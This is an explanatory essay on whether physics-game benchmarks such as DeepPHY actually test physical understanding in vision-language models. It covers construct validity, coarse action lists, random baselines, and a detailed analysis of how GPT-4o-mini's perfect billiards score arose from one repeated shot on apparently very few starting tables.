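# Do physics games test physical understanding in vision-language models, or only rules of thumb?

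## What would it mean for a model to understand the physics of a game?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Vo (2026), in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides these models into three parts. A visual encoder cuts the picture into small patches, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting mechanism feeds these numbers into a language model, the kind of program behind a text chatbot, which writes the answer piece by piece. Such a model can look at a photograph of a billiard table and say where the white ball lies. It can also play if another program converts its text into a shot.

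The shot itself happens in a physics simulator, a program that tracks the position, speed and mass of every object and computes, in small time steps, how gravity, friction and collisions move them. Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs in flimsy buildings, runs on one. Many simulators are deterministic, so the same move from the same starting position always gives the same result.

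A physics game benchmark is a fixed set of levels in a simulator and a rule for counting successes. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 tests of physical reasoning. In five of them a program acts on the scene, and in the rest it only responds to images or videos. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) brought the interactive kind to vision-language models, with billiards, Angry Birds, the rope-cutting game Cut the Rope and three collections of two-dimensional puzzles and control tasks. The model receives a picture of the level and names a move, the simulator plays the move out, and the benchmark records whether the goal was reached. Researchers take the share of successes as a sign of how well the model understands physics.

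A player can score well at a physics game without understanding its physics. Suppose a billiards player always aims straight at the nearest ball and hits it as hard as possible. On an uncluttered table, balls will drop into pockets fairly often. The player never works out where the struck ball will go after hitting a cushion, or where the white ball will stop, which a good player considers before every shot because it determines the next one. Someone who saw only the score could not tell the two players apart. A simple fixed strategy like this, which doesn't predict what will follow, is a rule of thumb, or heuristic. Xu and colleagues saw much the same habit in real models, which sent the ball at full power along the most direct line to a pocket, and they called one model's perfect billiards score misleading for that reason.

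### What an understanding player can do

A model that relies on rules may still understand the physics of a game. Melnik and colleagues grant that empirical rules can serve perfectly well as an intuitive grasp of physics. Understanding depends on how widely the rules apply. "Hit hard at the nearest ball" works only on easy tables, while "a ball leaves a cushion at about the angle at which it arrived" applies much more widely and lets a player work out new shots. Physical understanding is therefore best defined by what it lets a player do, and it comes in degrees.

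The most basic of these is describing which objects are in the scene, where they lie and what rests on what. Chow, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models on *PhysBench*, a set of 10,002 multiple-choice questions they wrote about the properties of objects, their relations, their surroundings and events such as collisions. GPT-4o did best, with 49.49 per cent correct, compared with 95.87 per cent for people. Chow and colleagues attributed most of the errors to misperception and missing knowledge. These models are now several generations old.

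Predicting the outcome takes more, because the player has to state what will happen from a given position. Physics questions are usually divided into four types, a classification Melnik and colleagues take from an earlier benchmark: descriptive, predictive, explanatory (why did the block fall?) and counterfactual (would it have fallen without the push?). *PhysVista* (2026) makes a similar division, with separate stages for seeing the physical state, reasoning about causes and judging whether a scene is physically plausible.

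In a game, a correct prediction helps little unless the player uses it to choose a move. Two programs in Melnik and colleagues' survey differ in whether they predict how objects will move before choosing. In the puzzle game Virtual Tools, the player drops one of three objects into a scene to get a red ball into a green area. The designers' solver samples random moves, tests each in a slightly noisy copy of the simulator, and plays the most promising one. If that fails, it uses the result to adjust its next guesses. In PHYRE, a similar game, the player places a ball to make two other objects touch. A standard PHYRE solver uses a neural network to score how likely each candidate placement is to work, then tries the highest-scoring ones without computing where any object will go.

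The workings of a vision-language model are much harder to inspect, and a written prediction is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. In one DeepPHY task, Claude 4.0 Sonnet had to steer a jointed arm towards a green object by choosing six control settings and predicting their effect. On its first, fifth and twelfth attempts it wrote, in varying words, that the arm would turn and stretch towards the object. The settings were identical on the first and fifth attempts, and only one of the six was different on the twelfth. Xu and colleagues interpret the sentences as accurate descriptions that the model failed to turn into control. One could also doubt that they were predictions at all, since they would have read the same whatever settings the model chose.

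Adjusting after failure is an even stronger ability. It means using the miss to choose the next shot, for example by raising the power when the bird drops short of the wall. A player who picks shots at random will also hit the wall eventually, so a hit after several tries isn't enough to show this ability.

The strongest evidence of understanding is success on a new layout or under new physics. PHYRE has 25 puzzle templates with 100 variants each, and testers can give a solver either new variants of familiar templates or entirely unfamiliar templates. The move-scoring network reached 77 per cent on familiar templates and 37 per cent on unfamiliar ones, on a measure that rewards solving a puzzle in few attempts. Changed physics, such as a slicker table or weaker gravity, would be harder still. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats the ability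 to answer what-if questions of this sort as a key indicator of scientific understanding. The same reasoning applies to games, because memorised shots do not help a model once a change in the physics makes them miss.

Games differ in how much prediction they require. *AI GameStore* (2026) grades this from 0 to 5, with 1 for knowing that walls are solid, 2 for knowing that a dropped object falls straight down, 3 for simulating trajectories, as in simple Angry Birds levels, and 5 for building and flying a rocket. But the grade assumes that the player reasons about the physics. Someone who fires at full power every time may still pass a level graded 3.

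### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists test for qualities such as personality that nobody can measure directly, so they ask whether a test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes this as how far a score counts as evidence for claims about the quality being tested. The same question applies to AI benchmarks because, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out, they also measure abstract qualities indirectly, unlike rulers and scales. *Measuring what Matters* divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In a billiards benchmark, the phenomenon might be physical understanding, the task potting balls within a set number of shots, the metric the share of tables cleared, and the claim that a model with a higher share understands physics better. If a model can pot the balls by a rule of thumb, the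 task doesn't reliably test physical understanding, and a better metric won't fix that.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers and found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. They advise measuring only the phenomenon itself, which includes checking whether a required answer format lowers scores.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They reasoned that two tests of reasoning should rank the models alike, and more alike than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge would. For abilities such as these, they often found no such difference. In some cases, benchmarks with a common design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. The study left out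 tasks with more than one turn, which excludes most games. But physics games also have a common design, in which the model receives a picture and returns a move in a rigid format, so a model that is merely good with that format could rank high on all of them.

Trained systems are known to exploit weak tests. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the standard test but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, some rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour were actually smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement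 but was reduced to guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. More tests with the same arrangement would not have revealed this, since a rule about position and a rule about shape give the same answers there.

Strictly speaking, shortcut learning happens in training, and the models in DeepPHY had no training on its levels. But the test has the same flaw, because its layouts let a crude rule pass. Vision-language models also bring their own shortcuts to picture tests. According to *MMGist* (2026), models given only the question text got 66.7 per cent right on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2 per cent on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100 per cent without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. On other tasks in the same work, removing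 the images lowered scores by up to 60 percentage points, so the fault lies with particular tests as much as with the models.

### Written physics and physical control

When a current model scores poorly in a physics game, the reason is probably not that it doesn't know the laws of motion. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics, each with a checkable answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the literature and write and run its own code, and 46 without web search.

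Such models also have little trouble with ordinary mechanics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six benchmarks on which leading models had scored badly. One problem was to find the tension in a rope holding together three touching balls on a smooth surface, with a fourth ball resting on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6), where *P* is the weight of a ball. The automatic grader gave it zero, although this equals the reference answer, √6*P*/18. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the same model had a reported score of 32.3 per cent, but it scored 87.5 per cent on the questions that remained after the physicists had repaired the test.

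A solver who can find that tension may still miss an easy shot. The written problem gives the weights and geometry in words, and the answer is a formula. In the game, the player starts with a picture and must find the positions in it, decide which quantities matter, estimate the result, and return an angle and a force, or a choice from a short list. Chandra and colleagues make a related point about research, where a concrete calculation appears only late, after somebody has turned a question into one. A game player has to do this too. Xu and colleagues found that their models were weak at this step, going from describing the physics to controlling it.

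The models in this comparison differ in age and in the tools they could use. The written results come from 2026 models, and GPT-6 Astra could run code. The DeepPHY models date from 2025 or earlier and had to name their moves directly. The comparison doesn't show how an agent would play if it could write its own billiards simulator.

### Two ways to misjudge a player

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with one student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, concluding that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a system has a capacity.

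Like the cheat, the billiards player with one hard shot will mislead a tester who goes by the score into crediting understanding that is absent, though the player doesn't intend to. *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts a definition that guards against this, under which a system has a capability if it succeeds reliably under suitable conditions, and not by coincidence. A shot that works because the balls happen to be lined up succeeds by coincidence, however many times a deterministic simulator repeats it.

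The opposite error is to miss understanding that a model has. Millière and Rathkopf call it auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the tested ability when something else may have caused it. In games, two other causes are likely. The model may misread the picture and aim correctly for a ball position that is wrong, or the list of moves may be too coarse to include a solution. PHYRE comes with 10,000 candidate placements for its ball, but Xu and colleagues cut the choice to 25 grid squares and five sizes, or 125 moves, because models handle continuous values badly. If none of these moves solves a puzzle, a model will fail it even if it predicts every outcome correctly.

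The audit by Ansari and colleagues shows how large this second error can get. On three of their benchmarks, only four of the 152 failures they examined were the model's fault; the rest came from faulty questions or faulty grading. But on those benchmarks they examined only questions that the model had failed on every try, so they could find hidden ability but not undeserved credit.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for both errors. Their puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The models also had to write down the rule. When the grids were given as text, with numbers for colours, OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than people, but about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with rules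 that were wrong or that the designers had not intended, compared with about 7 per cent for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule about the second smallest of the rarest numbers, which happened to yield the same colour. When the same grids were given as images, the bias reversed, and o3 stated the intended rule more often (40.0 per cent of the time) than it produced the correct grid (29.2 per cent).

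Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method just because people would not use it. A general procedure for addition counts as competence however strange it looks, whereas a table of memorised sums does not, because it fails on any sum outside the table. By the same standard, a model that chose its billiards shots by a calculation no human player performs would still understand the physics of the game, so long as the calculation also worked with the balls in new positions.

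## How is a physics game turned into a test for a vision-language model?

DeepPHY is a benchmark built from six existing games. Xu and colleagues released it in August 2025 and later published it at AAAI, a large AI conference. Angry Birds and Cut the Rope are phone games for people. PHYRE, I-PHYRE and Kinetix come from research on programs that solve puzzles or learn by playing, and Pooltool is a billiards simulator. None of the six was designed for a player that looks at a still picture and replies in text, so Xu and colleagues had to alter the pictures and the controls, and some of these changes removed part of the physics.

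### The six games

Facebook AI designed *PHYRE* (2019), a set of two-dimensional puzzles, to be simple for people and hard for the AI techniques of the time. In the part that DeepPHY uses, the player adds one red ball to the scene so that, once things start to fall, a green ball touches a blue or purple one. In I-PHYRE, the player removes grey blocks at chosen moments so that all the red balls drop into a pit. In Kinetix, the player controls a machine with motors and thrusters, such as a jointed arm, to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red.

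Pooltool is single-player nine-ball billiards. The player must pot the nine-ball and, on every shot, hit the lowest-numbered ball on the table first. In Angry Birds, the player must destroy every pig with a fixed number of birds. In Cut the Rope, a piece of candy hangs from ropes, and the player must get it into a small monster's mouth by cutting the ropes, popping bubbles and using air cushions.

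| Game | Levels or games | What the model chooses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 1,000 | one of 25 grid squares and one of 5 ball sizes | 10 attempts |
| I-PHYRE | 40 | which blocks to remove, and when | 10 attempts |
| Kinetix | 74 | a setting for each of up to 4 motors and 2 thrusters | 16 moves |
| Pooltool | 100 | one of 3 speeds and one of 9 spots on the white ball | 15 shots |
| Angry Birds | 34 | launch angle and power | one shot per bird |
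| Cut the Rope | 88 | a command, such as cutting a numbered rope or waiting | 10 |

The 1,000 PHYRE puzzles combine a test set of 500 variants of familiar templates with another of 500 puzzles from unfamiliar templates. The split suited PHYRE's original purpose, which *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents (2026)* describes as measuring how efficiently a program learns. DeepPHY's models had no training on either set, so Xu and colleagues merged them.

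### What the model sees

Xu and colleagues wanted to test physical reasoning, not skill at finding objects, so they made the objects easier to find. In PHYRE, the model receives the scene twice, once plain and once under a grid of numbered squares. In I-PHYRE, the removable blocks are numbered. The original Kinetix drawings showed motors and thrusters in almost the same colour, so the team redrew them and added labels such as M0 and T0. They replaced Pooltool's three-dimensional view with a flat one from above. In Cut the Rope, they numbered the pins and cushions, used an image-recognition program to track the bubbles, and paused the game after every command to give the model a new screenshot. They also left out 37 of the original 125 levels, mainly because the screen scrolls in them and the labels would no longer fit.

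They had some evidence that models needed this help. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 a Cut the Rope level with four ropes and asked how many there were and what each one connected. Gemini counted three. o3 counted four but misidentified what they connected, and it repeated the mistake after a hint.

Angry Birds was adapted much less for the model, which receives a raw screenshot and a text list of the birds it has. In discussing their results, Xu and colleagues write that their labels also cover slingshots, but this doesn't fit their description of the input. If the screenshot was raw, a model that fails an Angry Birds level may have misjudged where the pig was, which is a less likely explanation for a failure in PHYRE.

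### What the model can do

The bigger changes are to the moves. On DeepPHY's grid for PHYRE, neighbouring positions are a fifth of the scene apart, so a player who sees that the ball must land just left of a bar's tip may have no grid position that puts it there.

The coarse list of moves may leave some puzzles without a solution. Running all 125 moves on all 1,000 puzzles would show how many can be solved, and would take 125,000 short simulations. The published tables give scores for models and for random play, but not the highest score the list allows. For *ICPRL*, a follow-up by the same team, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) did search for every successful move when preparing training data from these puzzle games, and they skipped any puzzle that had none.

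Billiards lost more in being turned into a test. A struck ball leaves roughly along the line joining the two balls' centres at the moment of contact, and much of the skill in potting is choosing that line by aiming a little to one side of the ball. Pooltool allows the cue to point in any direction, but DeepPHY's software always points it directly at the lowest-numbered ball. The struck ball therefore sets off more or less straight ahead, and whether it heads towards a pocket depends on the layout. The software also ignores the height of the cue.

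The model chooses only a speed of 2, 5 or 8 metres per second and one of nine spots to hit on the white ball, which gives 27 possible moves. The spot determines the spin. Top spin makes the white ball run on after the collision, bottom spin pulls it back, and side spin changes how it leaves a cushion. These choices still pose a physical problem, because they decide where the white ball stops and therefore what the next shot looks like. But the model never aims. Xu and colleagues criticised models for playing along the most direct path into a pocket, although the models did not choose that path.

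In Kinetix, a motor can normally run at any strength in either direction. DeepPHY limits each motor to full forward, full reverse or off, and each thruster to full power or off, which still leaves 324 combinations for four motors and two thrusters. Each command holds for 16 simulator steps, because the pictures from one step to the next differ too little for a model to detect the change. A level lasts at most 256 steps, so the model gets at most 16 moves. It cannot give a half-strength push or a short tap, so it cannot solve a level that needs either.

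In Angry Birds and I-PHYRE, the model does write numbers. An Angry Birds shot consists of a whole-number angle from 0 to 90 degrees and a power from 0 to 1. The model does not control the mid-flight tap that, in the real game, makes a yellow bird accelerate or a blue bird split into three. DeepPHY instructs the model to assume the best possible use of this ability and to think only about the launch. Xu and colleagues list the evaluation of this game as manual, so presumably a person did the tapping. The model could not calculate a yellow bird's exact path because it could not determine when the bird would speed up.

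Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the game in *I-PHYRE* because other tests let a player change the starting scene and then only watch. In DeepPHY's version, the model lists blocks with a time for each, to about a tenth of a second, and must submit the whole list before anything moves. Xu and colleagues kept this procedure from the original evaluation. The model has to predict when a ball will reach a gap, which is demanding, but it cannot watch the ball and react.

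### Why the moves were cut down, and what it cost

Xu and colleagues sensibly use short lists because models are unreliable when they write their own numbers. A model might correctly judge that a ball should land near the left edge but write 0.31 where 0.13 would have worked, and that failure would have nothing to do with physics. A fixed list also lets the program read nearly every answer.

DeepPHY has no game in both a free-number version and a list version, so it is unclear how much the lists help. The reason for using lists also applies unevenly, since Angry Birds and I-PHYRE use free numbers.

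A short list of moves also makes it harder to tell understanding from guessing. Ten different guesses cover 8 per cent of all the moves in PHYRE. In Pooltool, where the software aims, a player that picked speed and spin at random potted the nine-ball within 15 shots in 48 per cent of games. A player that understood the physics would have to do far better than that to stand out, and with only 27 moves to choose from, it may have few ways to do so. I think the short list is defensible in PHYRE, where the lost precision mostly makes the test harder. In Pooltool it removed aiming, the central skill of the game.

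Other researchers have divided the possible moves in the same games differently. For PHYRE, the ICPRL team used 64 squares and eight sizes, or 512 moves. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) used 64 squares and three sizes, or 192 moves. All three works report results on DeepPHY's PHYRE, but their percentages are not comparable.

### Fresh starts and continuing games

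In PHYRE and I-PHYRE, if the ball misses, the scene resets to its starting state and the model tries again, up to ten times. For each earlier PHYRE attempt, the model gets the square and size it chose, a picture from the run, and a note that the move failed or was invalid, for example because the ball overlapped another object. This record numbers invalid moves as attempts too. The instructions forbid the model to repeat a failed choice. A model that understood why it missed could use this information to choose a better position, but even a model that understood nothing would keep trying new options because of the ban on repeats.

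In the other games, each move starts from where the last one left off. An Angry Birds tower stays damaged after the first bird, and in Kinetix, an arm that has started to swing is still swinging when the model makes its next choice. But DeepPHY uses the word "attempt" for both kinds of game, and its summary lists the limits under a single heading, "Max Attempts or Steps". It isn't clear whether the limit of 10 for Cut the Rope counts attempts or steps.

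This difference affects how to interpret the nearly identical settings that Claude 4.0 Sonnet chose for the jointed arm. That task comes from Kinetix, so the three "attempts" appear to have been three moves in one run. Keeping the motors turning the same way can be reasonable while the arm is still moving towards its target, whereas in PHYRE a failed move repeated from the same scene fails again.

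Pooltool's 15 attempts are 15 shots in one game, although in the benchmark's formal description all attempts at a task start from the same picture. According to the Pooltool instructions, potted balls stay off the table, except the white ball, which returns. So even a bad shot can help, because it moves the balls into a new layout for the next shot.

Xu and colleagues write that models choose their moves based on their past interaction with the game. In Kinetix, this means the last five scenes, the settings chosen in each, and the resulting distances between objects. In Angry Birds, it means the earlier shots with a picture. The published Pooltool instructions have no place for earlier shots, and the model sees only the current table. If those are the full instructions, a model cannot learn from its own play that a medium shot with top spin rolls too far, and potting a ball on the eighth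 shot is not evidence that it learned from the first seven.

The limit also matters. Memery and Subr reduced the limit in Pooltool from 15 shots to 10 because success rates came close to 100 per cent in early trials with 15.

### What the benchmark counts

The main measure is the success rate, the share of levels a model solves within the limit. Xu and colleagues tested 16 models and MOCK, a program that picks moves at random as a baseline. They report results over three runs. They also give average human scores, but only as a rough comparison. These scores come from two non-expert co-authors for Pooltool and Angry Birds, and from five crowd workers for Cut the Rope.

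Another measure, average attempts, is easy to misread because it counts only the levels a model solved. A model that solves a few easy levels on the first try and fails the rest will have a lower average than one that solves most levels but needs eight or nine tries for some. On I-PHYRE, Qwen-32B had the best average, 1.48 attempts, but solved only 17.5 per cent of the scenes, far fewer than the random baseline.

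The third measure is Pass@K. By the paper's definition it is the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts, but the PHYRE figures in the appendix do not fit that definition. All of these are percentages of puzzles solved with the direct prompt, which asks for a move without a prediction:

| Player | On the first attempt | Within ten attempts | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.87 | 23.06 | 22.5 | 33.5 |
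| Qwen-3B | 1.90 | 8.20 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Random baseline | 1.12 | 7.64 | 7.8 | 22.7 |

K appears to count whole runs of up to ten attempts each. If it counted single attempts, Pass@1 would equal the score on the first attempt, but it is close to the score after ten attempts, and the same is true of o3 on I-PHYRE. If K does count runs, Pass@5 is the share of puzzles that a player solved in at least one of five runs, which allows up to 50 attempts. The paper's text conflicts with this reading, because it refers to first-attempt scores below 4 per cent as Pass@1 and mentions only three runs, although Pass@5 would need five.

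Xu and colleagues report Pass@5 for PHYRE and Pass@3 for I-PHYRE in the main part of the AAAI version, where a reader could easily mistake them for success within five and three tries. The choice of measure can also change whether a model beats the random baseline. With the direct prompt, 13 of the 16 models beat it on PHYRE's ten-attempt success rate, but only three beat it on Pass@5.

The likely cause is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Xu and colleagues set it to a low value, 0.1, so a model tends to give much the same answers in every run. Qwen-3B gained nothing from four extra runs, while the random player, which makes new guesses each time, nearly tripled its score.

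## Why did one repeated billiards shot score 100 per cent?

GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, got the highest score in DeepPHY. With the direct prompt, it potted the nine-ball in every Pooltool game. Xu and colleagues looked at its answers and found that it had chosen medium speed with top spin on every shot of every game. They report that the nine-ball dropped on the eighth shot each time. The model therefore got its perfect score by repeating one game that it had won by luck.

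The table gives the percentage of games that some of the players had won by a given shot, all with the direct prompt.

| Player | Shot 1 | Shot 3 | Shot 6 | Shot 9 | Shot 15 | Average shots in games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 7.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 42 | 52.5 | 75 | 7.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 28.5 | 69 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5 | 38.5 | 51 | 57.5 | 68 | 4.17 |
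| o4-mini | 0 | 10 | 21 | 30 | 53 | 8.47 |
| Random baseline | 2.33 | 10 | 18.33 | 31.33 | 48 | 7.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 34.5 | 9.86 |
| o3 | 0 | 4.67 | 10 | 13 | 25.67 | 8.64 |
| People | | | | | 100 | 12.34 |

People also won every game, but they needed 12.34 shots on average. GPT-4o-mini needed fewer, though it probably isn't the more efficient player. A player who pots nine balls one at a time needs at least nine shots, and 12.34 is about what one would expect from people who clear the table in order and miss now and then. A player who wins in eight must have potted two balls with one shot or knocked the nine-ball in early. The rules allow this as long as the white ball hits the lowest-numbered ball first, and it can easily happen by accident.

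### How one game became a hundred

DeepPHY's automatic aiming takes a single command in the simulator. A beginner's script, pooltool's *Hello World*, racks nine balls, points the cue at the one-ball and strikes at 8 metres per second, the same speed as DeepPHY's "High" setting. The aiming command also accepts a cut angle, which sets how far off-centre the white ball hits the other ball. Another example, pooltool's *The 30 Degree Rule*, uses it to check a formula for the angle θ by which a rolling white ball turns off its line after a hit with cut angle φ. The formula assumes that the balls lose no energy and do not rub against each other:

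tan θ = (sin φ × cos φ) / (sin² φ + 2/5)

A cut of 30 degrees turns the white ball by about 34 degrees, whatever its speed. DeepPHY uses a cut of zero, so both balls stay on the line the software aimed along. A medium shot with top spin makes the white ball follow the struck ball. Whether a ball drops into a pocket depends on where that line leads and what the balls hit on the way.

Pooltool then simulates the shot without any randomness. Many simulators advance in small time steps, but Pooltool solves the equations of motion for the time of the next event, such as a collision, and jumps straight to it (Kiefl, 2024).

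The model's answers could still have varied, because a language model draws each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. The temperature setting changes the weights. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would pick "Medium" 60 per cent of the time and "High" 40 per cent. At DeepPHY's setting of 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the ratio between the two probabilities grows from 1.5 to about 58, and the model picks "Medium" more than 98 per cent of the time.

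Temperature doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini kept giving the same answer, since every shot moved the balls and the model received a new picture each time. A player could have scored as well without looking at the table.

The same shot would still have led to different games if the balls had started in different positions. Pooltool racks the balls for nine-ball randomly unless the user sets a seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable. Only the one-ball and the nine-ball have fixed places, and the other seven go into random spots. Each ball also shifts by up to a thousandth of its radius, about 0.03 millimetres. Collisions magnify such differences, so after eight shots two racks that had looked identical would have led to quite different tables. If the nine-ball fell on the eighth shot every time, the games must have started from one layout, or from very few. Xu and colleagues also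 attribute the score to fixed answers in a "non-random environment".

### What blind play achieves

The random baseline helps to estimate how lucky GPT-4o-mini was. The baseline won 2.33 per cent of games on the first shot and 48 per cent within fifteen shots. If every shot had a 2.33 per cent chance of winning, it would have won only about 30 per cent of its games. To win 48 per cent, it would need a constant chance *p* of about 4.3 per cent a shot, nearly twice the first-shot rate, because (1 − *p*)¹⁵ must equal 0.52.

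The random baseline's chance of winning rises because the table changes between shots, although its play doesn't improve. By the same calculation, its win rate per shot was about 4.0 per cent on shots two and three, 3.2 per cent on shots four to six, 5.6 per cent on shots seven to nine, and between 4 and 5 per cent after that. Early shots spread the balls out and leave some of them near pockets. Each low ball that drops also brings the nine-ball closer to being the software's target.

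So fifteen random shots win about half the time. DeepPHY has no scripted baseline that repeats one of the 27 moves. If such a player did about as well as the random one, about 13 of the 27 moves would win an average table within the limit, and each would win it again in every repeat. A fixed shot can only score 0 or 100 per cent on a single table, and on this estimate the two are about equally likely, so GPT-4o-mini had nearly an even chance of getting its perfect score by luck.

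### How much a hundred copies are worth

Winning on 100 different tables would have been strong evidence that GPT-4o-mini plays reliably, because even a player who wins on 97 per cent of tables would win 100 in a row only about once in twenty tries. Winning on one table is much weaker evidence, because a player who wins on only 5 per cent of tables would also do so once in twenty tries.

Statisticians have a standard formula for this problem, which also comes up when a survey questions several members of the same household. If *n* results have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. A hundred games therefore count as a hundred when *r* = 0, about two when *r* = 0.5, and one when *r* = 1, meaning every game is a copy.

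Most models in DeepPHY varied their shots, so their games were not exact copies. But if every game began from the same layout, a hundred games show only how often a model wins on that layout. They give almost no evidence of how it would do on another, and playing more games from the same start would not help.

### Figures that do not fit

GPT-4o-mini got its perfect score at medium speed, 5 metres per second where the maximum was 8, according to the appendix of Xu and colleagues' paper. This conflicts with their main text, which says that models consistently used maximum power and attributes the score to that habit. Full power may be a fair description of other models, but it can't explain GPT-4o-mini's score.

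The average is also wrong for a model that always won on the eighth shot, since it should be 8 and the table gives 7.50. Qwen-3B with the direct prompt and GPT-4o-mini with the prediction prompt both scored exactly 50 per cent, and Xu and colleagues marked both results as coming from fixed answers. In each case, every win came on the second shot and half the games were never won. A fixed shot on a single table could not win some games and lose others.

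Two starting tables would explain all of these results. If half the games began from each table, a model repeating the same shot could win on its second try from one table and never win from the other, which would give 50 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's direct-prompt games all ended between the seventh and ninth shots, so an average of 7.50 would mean a win on the seventh shot from one table and on the eighth from the other. The fourth marked result, Qwen-3B's 100 per cent with the prediction prompt and an average of 14 shots, also fits. The two tables might have come from two batches of 100 games, since most models' percentages go up in half-points, which requires at least 200 games. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and an error in counting shots could also account for the 7.50, though not for the scores of 50 per cent.

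The first-shot results support the idea that the games used very few different tables. In 30 of the 32 results across both prompts, the model never won on its first shot. The exceptions are Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 36.5 per cent, and Qwen-7B, at 23.5 per cent, both with the direct prompt. Varied tables should have given most models at least a few first-shot wins, as they would for a random player. If the games shared one or two openings, and only one or two of the 27 moves potted the nine-ball at once, a model that tended to choose such a move would often win on its first shot and the rest never would. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did not win by predicting the result, because it never won on its first shot with the prediction prompt.

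The number of games is also uncertain. The appendix gives 100 per model, and the main text refers to three runs. The percentages for the random baseline and o3 fit 300 games, but Qwen-32B's direct-prompt score of 14.29 per cent is one in seven, which is impossible with 100, 200 or 300 games.

These problems remain in the AAAI version, which Xu and colleagues published in March 2026. Its Pooltool paragraph still cites GPT-4o-mini's 100 per cent and still refers to maximum power, but its shortened results table no longer includes that model. The overview figure gives the best Pooltool score as 72.5 per cent, which is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result and the highest among the models shown there, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 75 per cent in the full table. The paper links to the benchmark's code, and checking how that code sets up the starting tables would settle the question about them. The answer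 also matters because other researchers have since used Pooltool to test models trained on different games.

### Scores below random play

With the direct prompt, the 16 models averaged 47.9 per cent, against 48 for random play. Eight beat random play and eight did worse. With the prediction prompt, the average was 52.0 per cent. As a group, then, the models gained almost nothing from seeing the table and knowing what spin does.

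The order of the models in Pooltool would also be strange if the score measured a general grasp of physics. GPT-4o-mini came first, although it did worse than random play in Cut the Rope (7.95 per cent against 11.36) and in Kinetix with labelled parts (13.24 against 21.40). o3 was the best model on both PHYRE and I-PHYRE, but it came near the bottom in Pooltool, winning only 25.67 per cent of its games, while GPT-4o won 34.5 per cent.

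A capable model could lose to random play if it chose gentle shots. A player who wants to control the white ball avoids hitting too hard, but hard shots cause more collisions, and each collision is another chance for the nine-ball to fall in by accident. When the software aims and the model cannot choose a cut angle, careful play may reduce those lucky pots and gain little. This is a guess, and it seems to conflict with the statement that models consistently used full power. Counting how often each model chose each of the 27 moves would test it.

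If the game used only one or two tables, o3's low score might also be an accident of the layout, because its usual shots may have been bad ones for those tables. The large swings between prompts fit this explanation. When Xu and colleagues asked for a prediction along with the move, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68 to 43 per cent, and Qwen-72B rose from 18 to 50.5. They conclude that the prediction prompt brought most models no significant improvement in this game and often made them worse, but 11 of the 16 scored higher with it. On so few tables, any change of wording that shifts a model's usual shot can move its score by dozens of points, so these changes are not good evidence about the effect of asking for predictions.

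### What the models that varied their shots were doing

Xu and colleagues separate the models that gave fixed answers from the other successful ones, which they say won by adjusting their shots during the game. They take the fixed answers as proof that those models lacked real physical reasoning. That seems right for GPT-4o-mini in this game, since its answers did not depend on the picture. They also conclude that every model they tested failed to grasp the finer physics of billiards, because none used spin to plan. The models rarely chose side spin to change an angle, or top or bottom spin to leave the white ball in a good place for the next shot. GPT-4o-mini did use top spin, but it did so on every shot, so it wasn't using spin to plan.

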